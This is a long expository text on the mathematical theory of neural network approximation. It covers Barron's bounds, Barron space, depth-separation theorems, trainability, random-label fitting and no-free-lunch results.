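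Polynomial and grid methods fix their basis functions in advance and adjust only the coefficients, while a network can also turn and shift its hidden units to suit the target. Barron proves a limit on how well fixed basis functions can do. For any n basis functions chosen before seeing the target, some function on the unit cube with a Barron constant up to a given limit has a squared error of at least order n^(−2/d), even with the best coefficients, where d is the number of inputs. With 20 inputs this is n^(−1/10), so halving the error takes about 1,000 times as many basis functions, compared with twice as many hidden units under the network bound.

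A fixed basis has difficulty because there are so many waves to approximate. In 20 variables, there are 30,045,015 waves of the form cos(2πk·x) where the entries of k are nonnegative whole numbers that add up to at most 10. These waves are orthogonal, meaning they behave like perpendicular directions in space. A basis of 15 million functions spans at most half as many directions, so for at least one wave, even the best combination of those functions misses at least half of the wave's mean square.

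If the waves in Barron's argument are scaled so that the counterpart of RC_f for the cube is 10, then for any 15 million fixed functions, some target has a mean-square approximation error of at least 0.006. A network with 15 million hidden units can approximate every function in the class with an error below 0.00003. Each unit has 22 parameters here, so a fairer comparison is with a network of 15 million parameters, or about 680,000 units. Its error is at most 0.0006, a tenth of the 0.006 bound for fixed functions.

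The two results prove that networks need fewer parameters only at tight tolerances. An error of 0.01 is too large, because the same count then rules out only bases with fewer than about 444,000 functions, while the 40,000 units in the network bound have 880,001 parameters.

With few inputs, networks can also do much better than the 1/n rate. Barron notes that with a single input, step units achieve a squared error of (RC_f/n)², so the example needs 100 units instead of 40,000. With many inputs, networks can improve only slightly on 1/n in the worst case, because the squared error cannot fall faster than order n^(−1−2/d), which is n^(−1.1) for d = 20 inputs.

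### When the constant grows with the number of inputs

Barron's bound can still depend on the number of inputs through C_f, though for some functions this dependence is weak. The Gaussian exp(−|x|²/2) has a Fourier transform equal to the density of a normal distribution, so its constant is the average length of a vector of d standard normal numbers, which is at most √d. With 100 inputs, C_f is at most 10, and on the ball of radius 1 the earlier figure of 40,000 units applies. The radius R can also grow with the number of inputs, which increases the number of units further, but not exponentially. If each of the 100 inputs ranges from −1 to 1, a ball containing all possible inputs needs R = 10, and the bound requires 100 times as many units.

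A product of simple waves behaves very differently. Let f be the product, over all d inputs, of the factors

(3 sin xⱼ + sin 3xⱼ) / (2√2).

Each factor stays between −1 and 1, but the amplitudes of its waves add up to √2. Multiplying the d factors multiplies these totals to give 2^(d/2), and every frequency vector in the product has length at least √d. The Barron constant is therefore at least √d × 2^(d/2), which is more than 4,500 for 20 inputs and more than 10¹⁶ for 100. For functions that depend only on the distance |x| from the origin, the integral for C_f contains the d-th power of the frequency, so Barron expects similar growth for most of them, though the Gaussian is an exception.

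Smoothness alone does not guarantee a moderate C_f. If a function of d inputs has continuous derivatives up to order d/2 + 2 (rounded down), C_f is finite on any ball, but the resulting bound on C_f includes a term for each partial derivative, and the number of terms grows exponentially with d. Barron's examples with moderate C_f have simple structure. They include sums and products of a few well-behaved functions, and decision trees on binary inputs, for which C_f is at most π times the number of inputs times the number of nodes.

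A huge constant makes the guarantee useless, but the function may still need only a few units. For example, the majority function has d binary inputs and outputs 1 if more than half of them are 1. With the usual Fourier representation for binary inputs, no power of d bounds its constant, but a single step unit computes it exactly. A smooth function of the sum of the inputs gives the same outputs and has a far smaller constant. Barron left open the general problem of finding the replacement with the smallest constant.

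Barron also said that the theorem avoids the curse of dimensionality for accuracy but not "in terms of computational complexity". The same bound holds if one adds units one at a time without revisiting earlier ones, which reduces each search to a single unit, but he knew of no algorithm that provably finds good units in time polynomial in d. Finite data add a further error, which grows with the number of units.

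### Barron space

Later work turned the class of functions with a finite constant into a function space. Schavemaker (2025) points out in *Does the Barron space really defy the curse of dimensionality?* that "Barron space" now has two meanings. One is the original Fourier class, in which both the total amplitude and the frequency-weighted total are finite. The other consists of functions that are averages over infinitely many hidden units.

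E, Ma and Wu (2021), in *The Barron Space and the Flow-induced Function Spaces for Neural Network Models*, use the definition by averages. For ReLU units on the cube [0, 1]ᵈ, a function belongs to their space if

f(x) = average of a · max(0, b·x + c)

over some probability distribution of the parameters a, b and c. The Barron norm ‖f‖ is the smallest achievable average of |a|(‖b‖₁ + |c|), where ‖b‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the input weights. Sampling m units gives a mean-square error of at most 3‖f‖²/m, by essentially the same argument as before.

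They also prove a converse, in which the size of a network is the same average of |a|(‖b‖₁ + |c|), taken over its m units. If a sequence of networks of any width, each of size at most Q, converges to a continuous function at every input, then that function lies in Barron space and has a norm of at most Q. For example, √x on the interval from 0 to 1 is outside the space, because its slope is unbounded near zero and a network of size Q has a slope of at most Q. The density theorems still apply to √x, but the size of the approximating networks must grow without limit as the error approaches zero.

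The two meanings overlap but are not the same. E and colleagues cite a result that a function belongs to their space if the total of its waves, weighted by the square of the frequency, is finite. This is a stronger requirement than a finite C_f. Schavemaker reports that the corresponding space for step units contains the original Fourier class, but the ReLU space does not contain all of it.

E and colleagues also connect Barron space with kernel methods, which in this setting fix the distribution of the hidden units before the data are used and adjust only the output weights. Each distribution gives a function space. A kernel method works in one of these spaces, and Barron space is the union of them all.

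### Smoothness, bits and what remains of the advantage

Recent papers question whether these results defeat the curse of dimensionality. Schavemaker begins with the classical pattern, in which the exponent is the smoothness divided by the number of inputs. An error of order n^(−1/2) would then normally require about d/2 derivatives, but Barron functions can have far fewer. For example, a function of x₁ alone that has a first derivative but no second derivative at some point can have a finite C_f that stays the same as inputs are added. Schavemaker agrees that the space of Barron functions defies the curse when smoothness is measured by ordinary derivatives.

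He then constructs a different scale of smoothness, which separates how a function varies with direction from how it varies with distance from the origin. He proves that Barron functions are smooth on this scale, and concludes that in this sense they are not an exception to the curse of dimensionality. This helps explain why shallow networks suit these functions, but it doesn't change the number of units in the theorem.

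The bit count that Mao and Xu propose leads to a stronger objection. For any class of functions, m bits can label at most 2ᵐ approximations, so the best possible worst-case error with m bits is the smallest radius at which 2ᵐ balls cover the class. This quantity is called metric entropy, and the pyramids above are a simple case of it. For functions with r derivatives, it falls as m^(−r/d). For functions in the ReLU Barron space with norm at most 1, it falls as

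m^(−1/2 − 3/(2d)).

These two rates are equal when r = (d + 3)/2. With 20 inputs, the Barron class is about as small as a class of functions with 11.5 derivatives (fractional orders have a standard definition). On a class that smooth, polynomials match the rate that networks reach on the Barron class, up to logarithmic factors. Networks with fixed hidden units and adjustable output weights do too. Mao and Xu conclude that the dimension-independent rate comes from the small size of the target class, not from an intrinsic advantage of the architecture.

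They apply the same accounting to deep ReLU networks, some of which reach an error of order N^(−2r/d) for functions with r derivatives, twice the classical exponent. But in the construction they analyse, small changes to the parameters can have exponentially large effects on the output, so storing each parameter safely takes a number of bits that grows as N². Measured in total bits, the exponent drops to 2r/(3d), which is below the classical r/d. They say a better construction might improve this figure.

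The bit count shows that the favourable rate depends on the class being small, since no architecture could achieve it on a class as large as the pyramids. But it compares the methods on different classes of equal size, with polynomials approximating very smooth functions and networks approximating Barron functions, which can be much rougher. Barron's lower bound compares the methods on the same class, and the bit count does not contradict it. The 30 million waves show how both results can hold. Identifying the target wave takes only 25 bits, so the class is small in bits. A fixed basis still needs millions of functions because the same functions must approximate every wave, whereas a network can adjust its units to the target.

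Rates also omit constants that depend on the number of inputs, d. Barron observed in 1993 that classical methods match his rate for functions with about d/2 derivatives, but need too many terms to be practical when d is large. Even a polynomial that is linear in each of 100 inputs separately has 2¹⁰⁰ coefficients, or about 10³⁰. For the Gaussian with 100 inputs on the unit ball, Barron's bound gives 40,000 units, or about four million parameters.

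## Functions that deep networks represent with far fewer units than shallow ones

Barron's bound counts the units in a single hidden layer. Some functions need far fewer units of the same kind when these are arranged in several layers. A depth-separation theorem shows, for a specific function, that some network of a given depth can compute or closely approximate it with few units, while every network of a smaller depth needs many more, usually exponentially more.

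This is compatible with universality because the density theorems put no limit on width. One hidden layer can still approximate the separating function, but it needs more units.

### The tent map

Matus Telgarsky introduced the standard example in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* (2015). It starts from the tent map on the interval from 0 to 1, which takes two ReLU units:

T(x) = 2 s(x) − 4 s(x − ½).

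T rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½, then falls back to 0 as x goes from ½ to 1. As x goes through the first half of the interval, T(x) takes every value from 0 to 1, so T(T(x)) traces a complete tent. It traces another over the second half. Each further application of T doubles the number of tents, so T composed k times, written Tᵏ, has 2ᵏ straight pieces with slopes of 2ᵏ and −2ᵏ.

A network computes Tᵏ, the k-fold composition of the tent map, with k hidden layers of two units each. If the units in layer j output u and v, both units in the next layer receive 2u − 4v, which equals Tʲ(x). For k = 20, this takes 40 units and 120 parameters, none larger than 4 in absolute value.

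With one hidden layer, the number of pieces grows much more slowly. A ReLU unit with one input has a single kink, where its weighted sum passes zero. A sum of units is linear between kinks, so m units give at most m + 1 pieces. T²⁰ has 1,048,576 pieces and therefore needs at least 1,048,575 units in one layer. One more unit is enough, because the first can set the initial slope and each of the others can change the slope at one kink.

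The same reasoning applies to intermediate depths. If a layer's inputs are all straight on each of P pieces, each of its m units adds at most one kink per piece, so the layer multiplies the number of pieces by at most m + 1. A network with L hidden layers therefore needs at least L(2^(20/L) − 1) units to compute T²⁰, and L × 2^(20/L) units are enough if each layer composes the tent map 20/L times.

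| Hidden layers | Units that are enough for T²⁰ | Units that every network needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,575 |
| 2 | 2,048 | 2,046 |
| 4 | 128 | 124 |
| 10 | 40 | 30 |
| 20 | 40 | 20 |

Most of the saving comes from the second hidden layer. In this construction, going from ten layers to 20 saves nothing.

The oscillations depend on the weights as well as the depth. *Depth-Width Trade-offs for ReLU Networks via Sharkovsky's Theorem* (2019) studies how changing the weights of such a small network affects what its compositions can represent. In an extreme case, halving the two output weights lowers the tent's peak to ½. The map then leaves every value from 0 to ½ unchanged, so applying it again has no effect, and twenty layers of it still produce only two straight pieces.

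Counting units is also only one way to measure a network's size. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) uses a norm that takes the size of the weights into account, and proves that the norm needed to represent Tᵏ grows exponentially with k at every depth. By that measure, depth brings little or no benefit, because both networks in the example have to produce a slope of about a million. The single-layer network does this with output weights of about two million, while the deep network uses small weights and doubles the slope at every layer. Having fewer units still makes the deep network easier to store and run.

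### From exact representation to approximation

So far the argument only rules out exact copies. To rule out good approximations, Telgarsky counts how often a function crosses the level ½.

T²⁰ alternates between 0 and 1, so a function whose uniform error is below ½ must lie below ½ at every valley and above ½ at every peak, and therefore must cross the level ½ at least 1,048,576 times. Each straight piece crosses that level at most once, so a network with a single hidden layer again needs at least 1,048,575 units. The constant function ½ has a uniform error of ½, so no smaller network with one hidden layer has a lower error than this constant.

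A network could still be close on average, and a lemma in Telgarsky (2016), *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, deals with this case. Suppose that the crossings divide the interval into F stretches for the target and G stretches for the network. On each of the network's stretches, the target keeps switching sides, so the network is on the wrong side about half the time. The exact statement is that on at least

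½ (1 − 2G/F)

of the target's stretches, the network is on the wrong side throughout. With 100,000 units in one layer, G is at most 100,002, and F is 1,048,577, so the network is wrong on at least 40% of the stretches. The average distance on such a stretch is at least ¼, so the average distance over the whole interval is at least 0.10. The constant ½ achieves 0.25.

Telgarsky's general theorem holds for any number of input variables, with distances averaged uniformly over the unit cube. For every k there is a ReLU network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 units whose average distance from every network with at most k layers and 2ᵏ units is at least 1/64. For k = 20 this compares 24,012 units in 16,008 layers with about a million units in 20 layers. The theorem shows a saving in units only for larger k, since at k = 10 the deep network has more units than the shallow ones. Zhao gives a version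 that needs only about k² layers. Its target function is the tent map composed k² + 2 times, which takes 804 units for k = 20.

The theorem holds for shallow networks with any weights. It covers ReLUs, other piecewise polynomial units and maximum operations, but not sigmoids, because the proof relies on counting polynomial pieces.

Telgarsky also shows that networks of any fixed shape, including deep ones, fail at some tasks. One is fitting random labels, which lack the structure that lets depth help. If a network has p parameters and l layers, and a number of points of order pl², up to a logarithmic factor, are given random yes-or-no labels, then with high probability no choice of weights gets more than three quarters of the labels right.

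### One extra layer in high dimension

The tent map example has one input but needs many layers and an enormous slope. In *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks*, Eldan and Shamir (2015) instead compare networks of depth two (one hidden layer) with networks of depth three (two hidden layers) as the number of inputs d grows.

Their theorem states that for every large enough d, there is a bounded function g that a depth-three network of width proportional to d^(19/4) can compute. There is also a distribution of inputs on which every depth-two network narrower than ce^(cd) approximates g with a mean-square error of at least c, where c is a positive constant that does not depend on d.

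The function g is nearly radial, meaning it depends almost entirely on the distance |x| from the origin. It approximates a function that jumps between thin spherical shells. A depth-three network can easily approximate such functions. Its first hidden layer approximates the square of each input, the squares sum to |x|², and the second hidden layer applies a function to this sum.

The proof that depth-two networks fail uses the Fourier transform. A hidden unit varies in only one direction, so its Fourier transform lies on a line through the origin. Eldan and Shamir choose an input distribution that thickens each line into a tube of fixed radius. Far from the origin, n such tubes cover only about ne^(−d) of the area of each sphere centered at the origin. The target's transform, weighted in the same way, spreads evenly over all directions and has much of its mass far from the origin. The network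 misses most of that mass unless n is exponential in d.

This argument holds for weights of any size, even if every hidden unit has a different activation function. But it relies on that particular input distribution, which has heavy tails and extends over the whole space.

Daniely (2017), in *Depth Separation for Neural Networks*, gives a much shorter proof with a more natural distribution. The input is a pair of vectors x and x′ of length 1, drawn uniformly and independently from the sphere in d dimensions, and the target is

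sin(πd³ x·x′).

Daniely's argument expands functions on the sphere in polynomials of increasing degree, much as Fourier analysis uses waves of increasing frequency. The target has a substantial part of degree d² or higher. Each hidden unit depends on x and x′ only through one direction for each, and its overlap with each high-degree component is at most the unit's size divided by √N, where N is the number of independent functions of that degree on the sphere. For d = 50, √N is about 10⁵¹. Many units or large weights can make up for the small overlap, so the proof needs a limit on the weights, which Daniely sets at 2ᵈ.

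Under that cap, a depth-two ReLU network needs at least 2^(c·d log d) units, for some constant c > 0, to bring the mean-square error below about 0.0003. A depth-three network can reach a uniform error of ε with a width of at most 16πd⁵/ε, which is polynomial in d but can still be very large. For d = 50 and ε = 0.01, it is about 1.6 trillion, compared with a lower bound of more than 10¹⁷ at depth two. For d = 30 and the same ε, the depth-three width is about 120 billion and the depth-two lower bound is only about 300,000, so the two bounds show no advantage for depth at that size.

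### Steepness, accuracy and the choice of inputs

Daniely's target has slopes of up to πd³, or about 390,000 for d = 50. *Depth Separations in Neural Networks: What is Actually Being Separated?* (Safran, Eldan and Shamir, 2019) examines whether the difficulty comes from the number of inputs or from this steepness. Dividing a function by its largest slope gives a function with slopes of at most 1, but it also divides every approximation error by the same number. Approximating a steep target to within a constant error is therefore equivalent to approximating the rescaled function to within a much smaller error.

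For gentle radial functions, the exponential dependence on d disappears. Safran, Eldan and Shamir prove that if the slope is at most 1, a depth-two network of width

exp(O(ε⁻⁹ log(d/ε)))

reaches a uniform error of ε on the unit ball, where O(·) hides a constant factor. For any fixed ε this is polynomial in d. It is hardly a practical recipe, since ε = 0.1 makes the exponent of d about a billion (they say that the power 9 may be improvable). With d fixed, the width is polynomial in 1/ε instead. No bound can be polynomial in both, even for the plain cone max(0, 1 − |x|), which does not oscillate at all. Under a heavy-tailed distribution, bringing the error on the cone down to order d⁻⁶ takes a depth-two network exponentially many units.

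That left open whether any non-radial function with bounded slope needs exponential width at constant error. *Depth Separations in Neural Networks: Separating the Dimension from the Accuracy* (Safran, Reichman and Valiant, 2024) gives an example. The function takes two lists of d bits, encoded in its inputs, counts the positions where both bits are 1, and outputs 1 if the count is odd. The inputs come from tiny cubes inside the unit ball, one for each combination of bits. Another 2d inputs don't affect the output but keep the cubes a constant distance apart, which bounds the slope.

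A depth-three ReLU network computes this function exactly. It uses two units per position to detect pairs of 1s, and another d + 1 units form a zigzag function that determines whether the number of pairs is odd or even. The total is 151 units when d = 50. A depth-two network has a mean-square error above 1/400 unless its width or its weights are exponential in d. The proof shows that a more accurate depth-two network without exponential width or weights could be converted into a small circuit that computes the same function of bits without error, which a classical theorem rules out.

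The special input distribution also matters here. The same paper cites a result by Hsu and colleagues that, for inputs spread evenly over the unit cube, one hidden layer of polynomial width can approximate every function of bounded slope to any fixed mean-square error.

*Depth separation beyond radial functions* (Venturi, Jelassi and colleagues, 2021) extends Eldan and Shamir's theorem to some rapidly oscillating functions that are not radial. It also proves that a network with one hidden layer of polynomial size can match a deep network to any fixed error, on inputs within a bounded distance of the origin, if the deep network's weights and the slopes of its activation functions stay bounded as d grows. The 2024 example does not meet these conditions because the weights of its depth-three network grow with d.

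The table lists the assumptions. Its last column gives the error at which the shallower network must be exponentially large. These errors apply after rescaling every target to have a bounded slope and the inputs so that most lie in the unit ball. The figures in powers of d come from the 2024 paper.

| Result | Depths compared | Inputs | Weights of the shallower network | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
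| Telgarsky | k and about 2k³ | even over the unit cube | any | exponentially small |
| Eldan and Shamir | 2 and 3 | heavy-tailed | any | order d⁻⁵ |
| Daniely | 2 and 3 | pairs of unit vectors | at most 2ᵈ | order d⁻³ |
| Safran and colleagues, 2019 (cone) | 2 and 3 | heavy-tailed | any | order d⁻⁷ |
| Venturi and colleagues | 2 and 3 | heavy-tailed | any | order d⁻⁵ |
| Safran and colleagues, 2024 | 2 and 3 | tiny cubes in the unit ball | less than exponential | constant |

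No one has yet proved that any function requires superpolynomially more units at depth two than at depth three when inputs are bounded and weights are unrestricted. Every known proof of such a gap either allows unbounded inputs or restricts the weights.

### Greater depths and circuit complexity

Telgarsky's theorem separates any fixed depth from a depth that keeps growing. For two fixed depths, such as five and ten, the tent map gives only a polynomial saving in units, as the table for T²⁰ suggests. Exponential separations between fixed depths exist for depths two and three, but not for any larger pair.

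Theorists have studied the same question for circuits since the 1980s, and *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) points out the parallel with Telgarsky's result. Results about circuits don't carry over directly to neural networks, though. Circuits of "and", "or" and "not" gates with a fixed number of layers need exponential size to decide whether the number of 1s among d bits is odd. Eldan and Shamir note that a network with a single hidden layer can do this with d + 1 step units, because each unit can compare the sum of all the bits with its own threshold.

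Threshold circuits resemble neural networks more closely. Their inputs are bits, and every unit, including the output, is a step unit. Vardi and Shamir (2020), in *Neural Networks with Small Weights and Depth-Separation Barriers*, prove that progress on depth separation for neural networks would bring progress on depth separation for threshold circuits. If polynomial-width ReLU networks of some fixed depth k′ can approximate a function that those of depth k cannot, where 4 ≤ k < k′, then polynomial-size threshold circuits of depth 3k′ + 1 can compute some function that those of depth k − 2 cannot.

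For k = 4 and k = 5, this would settle decades-old questions about threshold circuits of depth two (with unlimited weights) and depth three. From k = 6, the "natural proofs" barrier of Razborov and Rudich is a further obstacle. Small threshold circuits of depth four can probably generate functions that no efficient test distinguishes from random ones. If they can, the usual methods for proving that circuits cannot compute a function do not work for these circuits.

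The proof converts a network with arbitrarily large weights into one of depth 3k + 3 with polynomially bounded weights. Most of the new network's layers form a threshold circuit, so if a shallower circuit could always replace those layers, a shallower network could replace the whole network. The theorem assumes that the function's values and nearly all inputs are polynomially bounded, and that the inputs are not concentrated in extremely small regions.

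It is still open whether networks of some larger fixed depth can represent some functions with far fewer units than depth-three networks, and the barrier does not apply to this question. Radial functions and functions of a single input cannot settle it, because Vardi and Shamir show that depth-three networks already match networks of any greater fixed depth on them (for radial functions, they also assume a radial input distribution). Theorems at greater depth are lacking mostly because they are hard to prove, so their absence is little evidence about whether depth helps there.

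### Training on the separating functions

A separation theorem compares the best networks of each depth, which training may not find. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019) studied this with fractals in *Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?* Their simplest example is the Cantor set, which is built by removing the middle third of the interval from 0 to 1, then the middle third of each remaining interval, and so on. After n steps, points in the remaining intervals are labeled 1 and points in the gaps are labeled −1. A network of depth 2n + 1 and width 10 can label every point correctly by folding the copies of the pattern onto each other, much as the tent map does, while a network with few layers needs width exponential in n.

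Whether training works depends on where the negative examples lie. If they all lie in the gaps removed at the last step, then at a typical random starting point half of the predictions are wrong and the gradient of the expected loss is exactly zero, so gradient descent on that loss never changes the network. The gradient is zero because the kinks of a random network almost never fall inside the tiny intervals that hold the data, which makes the network linear on each interval. The positive and negative examples within an interval have the same average position, so their contributions to the gradient cancel. With a finite sample the gradient is not exactly zero, but Malach and Shalev-Shwartz argue, less formally, that noisy steps are very unlikely to lead to a good solution.

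The theorem assumes a particular random initialisation and loss, and it requires extreme distributions. For a network of depth 100 and width 10 to get stuck with 99% probability, the bound requires 39 steps, which makes the gaps about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁹ wide. This is far narrower than the spacing between neighbouring 64-bit numbers over most of the interval.

Their experiments used a milder case, a two-dimensional Cantor set with five levels and 50,000 training examples. When the negative examples were spread evenly over the levels, deeper networks did clearly better, and a wide enough network of depth five reached almost zero error. As the negative examples moved to the finest level, accuracy dropped sharply. On another fractal, the Sierpinski triangle, the effect vanished once the networks were wide enough.

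Malach and Shalev-Shwartz conjectured that gradient methods fail in general when shallow networks can do almost no better than guessing. Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2021), in *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks*, proved a version of this for depth-three networks. If even very wide depth-three networks cannot beat the zero function by a small margin, gradient descent on a deep network barely lowers the loss in any polynomial number of steps. The theorem assumes that inputs are spread evenly over the unit cube, that gradients of the expected loss are exact, and that the network's output and gradients change at a limited rate near the starting point. Malach and colleagues conclude that gradient descent cannot learn Telgarsky's function.

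Under squared loss, the target affects the slope of the loss with respect to a parameter θ only through the average of the target times ∂g/∂θ, the rate at which the network's output changes with θ. If ∂g/∂θ varies with the input at a rate of at most 1, replacing T²⁰ with the constant ½ changes this average by less than 0.0000003, because the part of each tent above ½ cancels the part below. The network therefore trains almost exactly as if every label were ½.

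However, according to the 2024 paper by Safran and colleagues, Safran and Lee gave a separation in which gradient descent on the deeper network provably learns the target from finite data. Their target does not oscillate, and depth-two networks of moderate size fail to approximate it only once the required error falls to order d⁻³. The theorem of Malach and colleagues does not exclude this, because it covers only targets that shallow networks cannot approximate even roughly. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz observe that real data often resemble the favourable case, where shallower networks already perform well and deeper ones perform better.

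Whether gradient descent can learn the 2024 target, the parity of matching 1s, is an open question. Safran and colleagues hope that the target's small, sparse depth-three network makes learning feasible. One reason for doubt is that fixing one of the two lists turns the function into the parity of some of the bits in the other. Malach and colleagues show that no efficient algorithm can learn parities if it sees only approximate averages over the data, rather than individual examples. Their result does not settle the question because it concerns the whole class of parities, any of which might be the target, while the 2024 function is a single known one.

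## What a finite sample leaves undetermined

Density and depth-separation theorems take the target function as given, but in supervised learning the training sample contains only labels, often noisy, at a finite number of inputs. Estimation error arises because the training procedure has to infer the rest of the function from these labels.

### Fitting arbitrary labels

Hornik and colleagues proved in 1989 that for any n examples with distinct inputs, whatever their labels, some network with n hidden units reproduces every label exactly. The result requires a squashing function that actually reaches 0 and 1, as a step unit does.

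The staircase construction for one input also works for several inputs. We choose a direction a in which the values a·x all differ, sort the examples by this value, and place one step just below each value. The height of each step is the change in label from the previous example.

For any new input x* and any number v, we can add the pair (x*, v) to the list and repeat the construction. This gives a network with n + 1 units that fits the whole sample and outputs v at x*. Zero training loss alone therefore does not restrict the prediction at x*.

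The networks need not be large. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) prove that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n distinct inputs of d numbers each. The count is low because all hidden units share the same d input weights, so each example adds only one threshold and one output weight. For 50,000 colour images of 28 by 28 pixels, or 2,352 numbers each, this comes to 102,352 weights, while networks for such images often have more than a million.

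### The random-label experiment

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether ordinary training finds such fits. They replaced the label of each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images with one of the ten classes, chosen at random. They left everything else unchanged, including the step sizes. A random label has no connection with its image, so no network could do better than 10% accuracy on new images.

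The table gives their results without data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) or weight decay (a penalty on large weights). Inception and AlexNet are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image. The other two are plain networks in which every unit receives all the outputs of the previous layer.

| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy after training on true labels | Training accuracy on random labels | Test accuracy after training on random labels |
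|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Plain, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| Plain, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, an Inception network trained on random labels fitted 95.20% of them and classified 0.11% of the test images correctly. With true labels and the same settings, it classified 59.80% of the test images correctly. Fitting random labels took longer than fitting true ones, but only by a small constant factor. Convolutional networks even reached zero training error on images made of random pixels.

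These results rule out one kind of explanation for why trained networks work on new data. A classical bound limits the gap between training and test error using the capacity of the network class, which is roughly the number of different labellings the class can produce. But the class is the same for true and random labels, so a bound that depends only on the class and the sample size must allow a gap of 90 percentage points in both cases, which makes it useless for the true labels.

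Training on random labels differs somewhat from training on true ones. For example, AlexNet with weight decay failed to converge on random labels. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted all of them, but test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. The networks evidently learned the pattern in the remaining true labels while memorising the random ones.

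### No free lunch

A clever algorithm might still choose well among the perfect fits. The no-free-lunch theorem limits what any algorithm can achieve without assumptions about the target. Hirata (2026), in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning*, gives a machine-checked proof of a textbook version, which concerns yes-or-no labels:

for every learning algorithm and every sample size m smaller than half the number of possible inputs, there is a distribution of labeled examples such that some function makes no errors at all, yet with probability at least 1/7 over the sample, the algorithm's output is wrong on more than 1/8 of new examples.

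The condition on m hardly matters in practice. Black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels already allow about 10²³⁶ inputs.

Sutherland (2023) gives a short proof in *Lower Bounds / No Free Lunch*. It uses 2m equally likely inputs, each labelled by a coin toss. A sample of m examples misses at least half of them. The algorithm has no information about the labels of inputs outside the sample, so it gets half of them wrong on average. Its average error is therefore at least ½ × ½ = ¼, and at least one labelling must give an average error that high. Since no error exceeds 1, the error for that labelling is above 1/8 with probability at least (¼ − 1/8)/(1 − 1/8) = 1/7.

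For each of these labellings, the interpolation theorem guarantees that some network matches it exactly, so the algorithm can fail even though the approximation error is zero.

In an older version, due to David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer, every algorithm has the same error on unseen inputs when averaged over all possible labellings. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate this with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl has three yes-or-no features, so there are eight possible bowls, and each is either tasty or not. Suppose the sample covers six of them. The other two can be labelled in four ways. Whatever an algorithm predicts for these two, it gets both right in one case, one right in two cases and neither right in one, so its average error is ½.

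Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. By his reasoning, choosing the algorithm that performs best on held-out data, as cross-validation does, is no more justified than choosing the one that performs worst. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) infers that scientists who prefer cross-validation must be assuming something about which target functions are likely.

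Sterkenburg and Grünwald dispute the equivalence claim. The average treats all labellings as equally likely, which makes the labels of unseen inputs independent of everything in the sample. They argue that this amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. Their objection seems right, since anyone who thought all labellings equally likely would have to expect 10% accuracy on unseen images from the networks trained on true CIFAR-10 labels, and Inception reached over 85%. They do accept the weaker claim that no algorithm works for every target, so any rule that turns data into predictions favours some functions over others.

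They add that many standard methods take both the data and a class of candidate functions as input. The choice of class expresses the assumption, and such a method can have a guarantee relative to that class.

### Letting the width grow with the sample

A guarantee of this kind needs a class with limited capacity, usually measured by the VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Sutherland's version of the theorem applies whenever the sample size m is at most half the VC dimension, even if the correct function belongs to the class. Larger samples are still subject to a lower bound on error. For example, if the VC dimension is one million, for any sample size below about 3.1 million, some distribution gives an error above 1% with a probability of at least 1%.

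Networks of a fixed finite width usually have finite VC dimension, but by the interpolation theorem the union over all widths has infinite VC dimension. So for the union, no single sample size is enough for every target. The density theorems require this same union.

One remedy is to let the network's width depend on the number of examples, N. Hamers and Kohler (2006), in *Nonasymptotic bounds on the L2 error of neural network regression estimates*, explain that minimising the training loss over all functions only interpolates the data. To reduce both approximation error and estimation error, the class of networks has to grow, but more slowly than the sample.

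Hornik and colleagues had pointed to this solution in 1989, under the name "method of sieves". White (1990), in *Connectionist Nonparametric Regression*, worked it out and proved consistency, meaning that the distance between the best-fitting network and the training target tends to zero as N grows. Lugosi and Zeger (1995), in *Nonparametric Estimation via Empirical Risk Minimization*, proved it for mean-square error under every distribution in which the labels have a finite mean square. Write k for the width and β for a cap on the sum of the absolute output weights. It is enough that k and β grow without limit while

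k β⁴ log(kβ²) / N

tends to zero. A width of √N and a cap of log N satisfy this.

Consistency is compatible with the no-free-lunch theorem because the sample size needed for a small error depends on the target. Consistency means that a large enough sample exists for each target, while the no-free-lunch theorem implies that at any fixed sample size, some target still gives a large error. Someone with a million examples and an unknown target therefore cannot infer from consistency whether a million is enough.

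### How fast the error falls

A rate requires an assumption about the target. Barron (1994), in *Approximation and Estimation Bounds for Artificial Neural Networks*, added the effect of sampling to his approximation theorem. For targets with Barron constant C_f, n hidden units, d inputs and N examples, the expected mean-square error is at most of order

C_f²/n + (nd/N) log N.

The first term is the approximation error. The second is the estimation error, which grows with nd, roughly the number of parameters, and shrinks with N.

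To find the best width, set the derivative with respect to n to zero:

−C_f²/n² + (d/N) log N = 0, so n = C_f √( N / (d log N) ).

At this width the two terms are equal, and the total is

2 C_f √( (d/N) log N ).

Suppose C_f = 10 and d = 20, and set the unknown constant factors to 1. With a million examples, the width that minimizes the bound is about 600, and the bound is 0.33. With 100 million examples, that width is about 5,200 and the bound is 0.04. A network of 40,000 units would reduce the approximation term to 0.0025, but with a million examples the estimation term would be about 11. Adding units never worsens the approximation guarantee, but with a fixed number of examples it eventually makes the total bound too large to be useful.

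This is an upper bound, so it doesn't show that wide networks do badly. The Inception network in the table has 33 parameters per training image and still classifies most new images correctly. Barron's estimator also requires the best fit within the class. Hamers and Kohler note that this fit is usually impossible to compute in applications, and that the standard descent method may stop at a local minimum.

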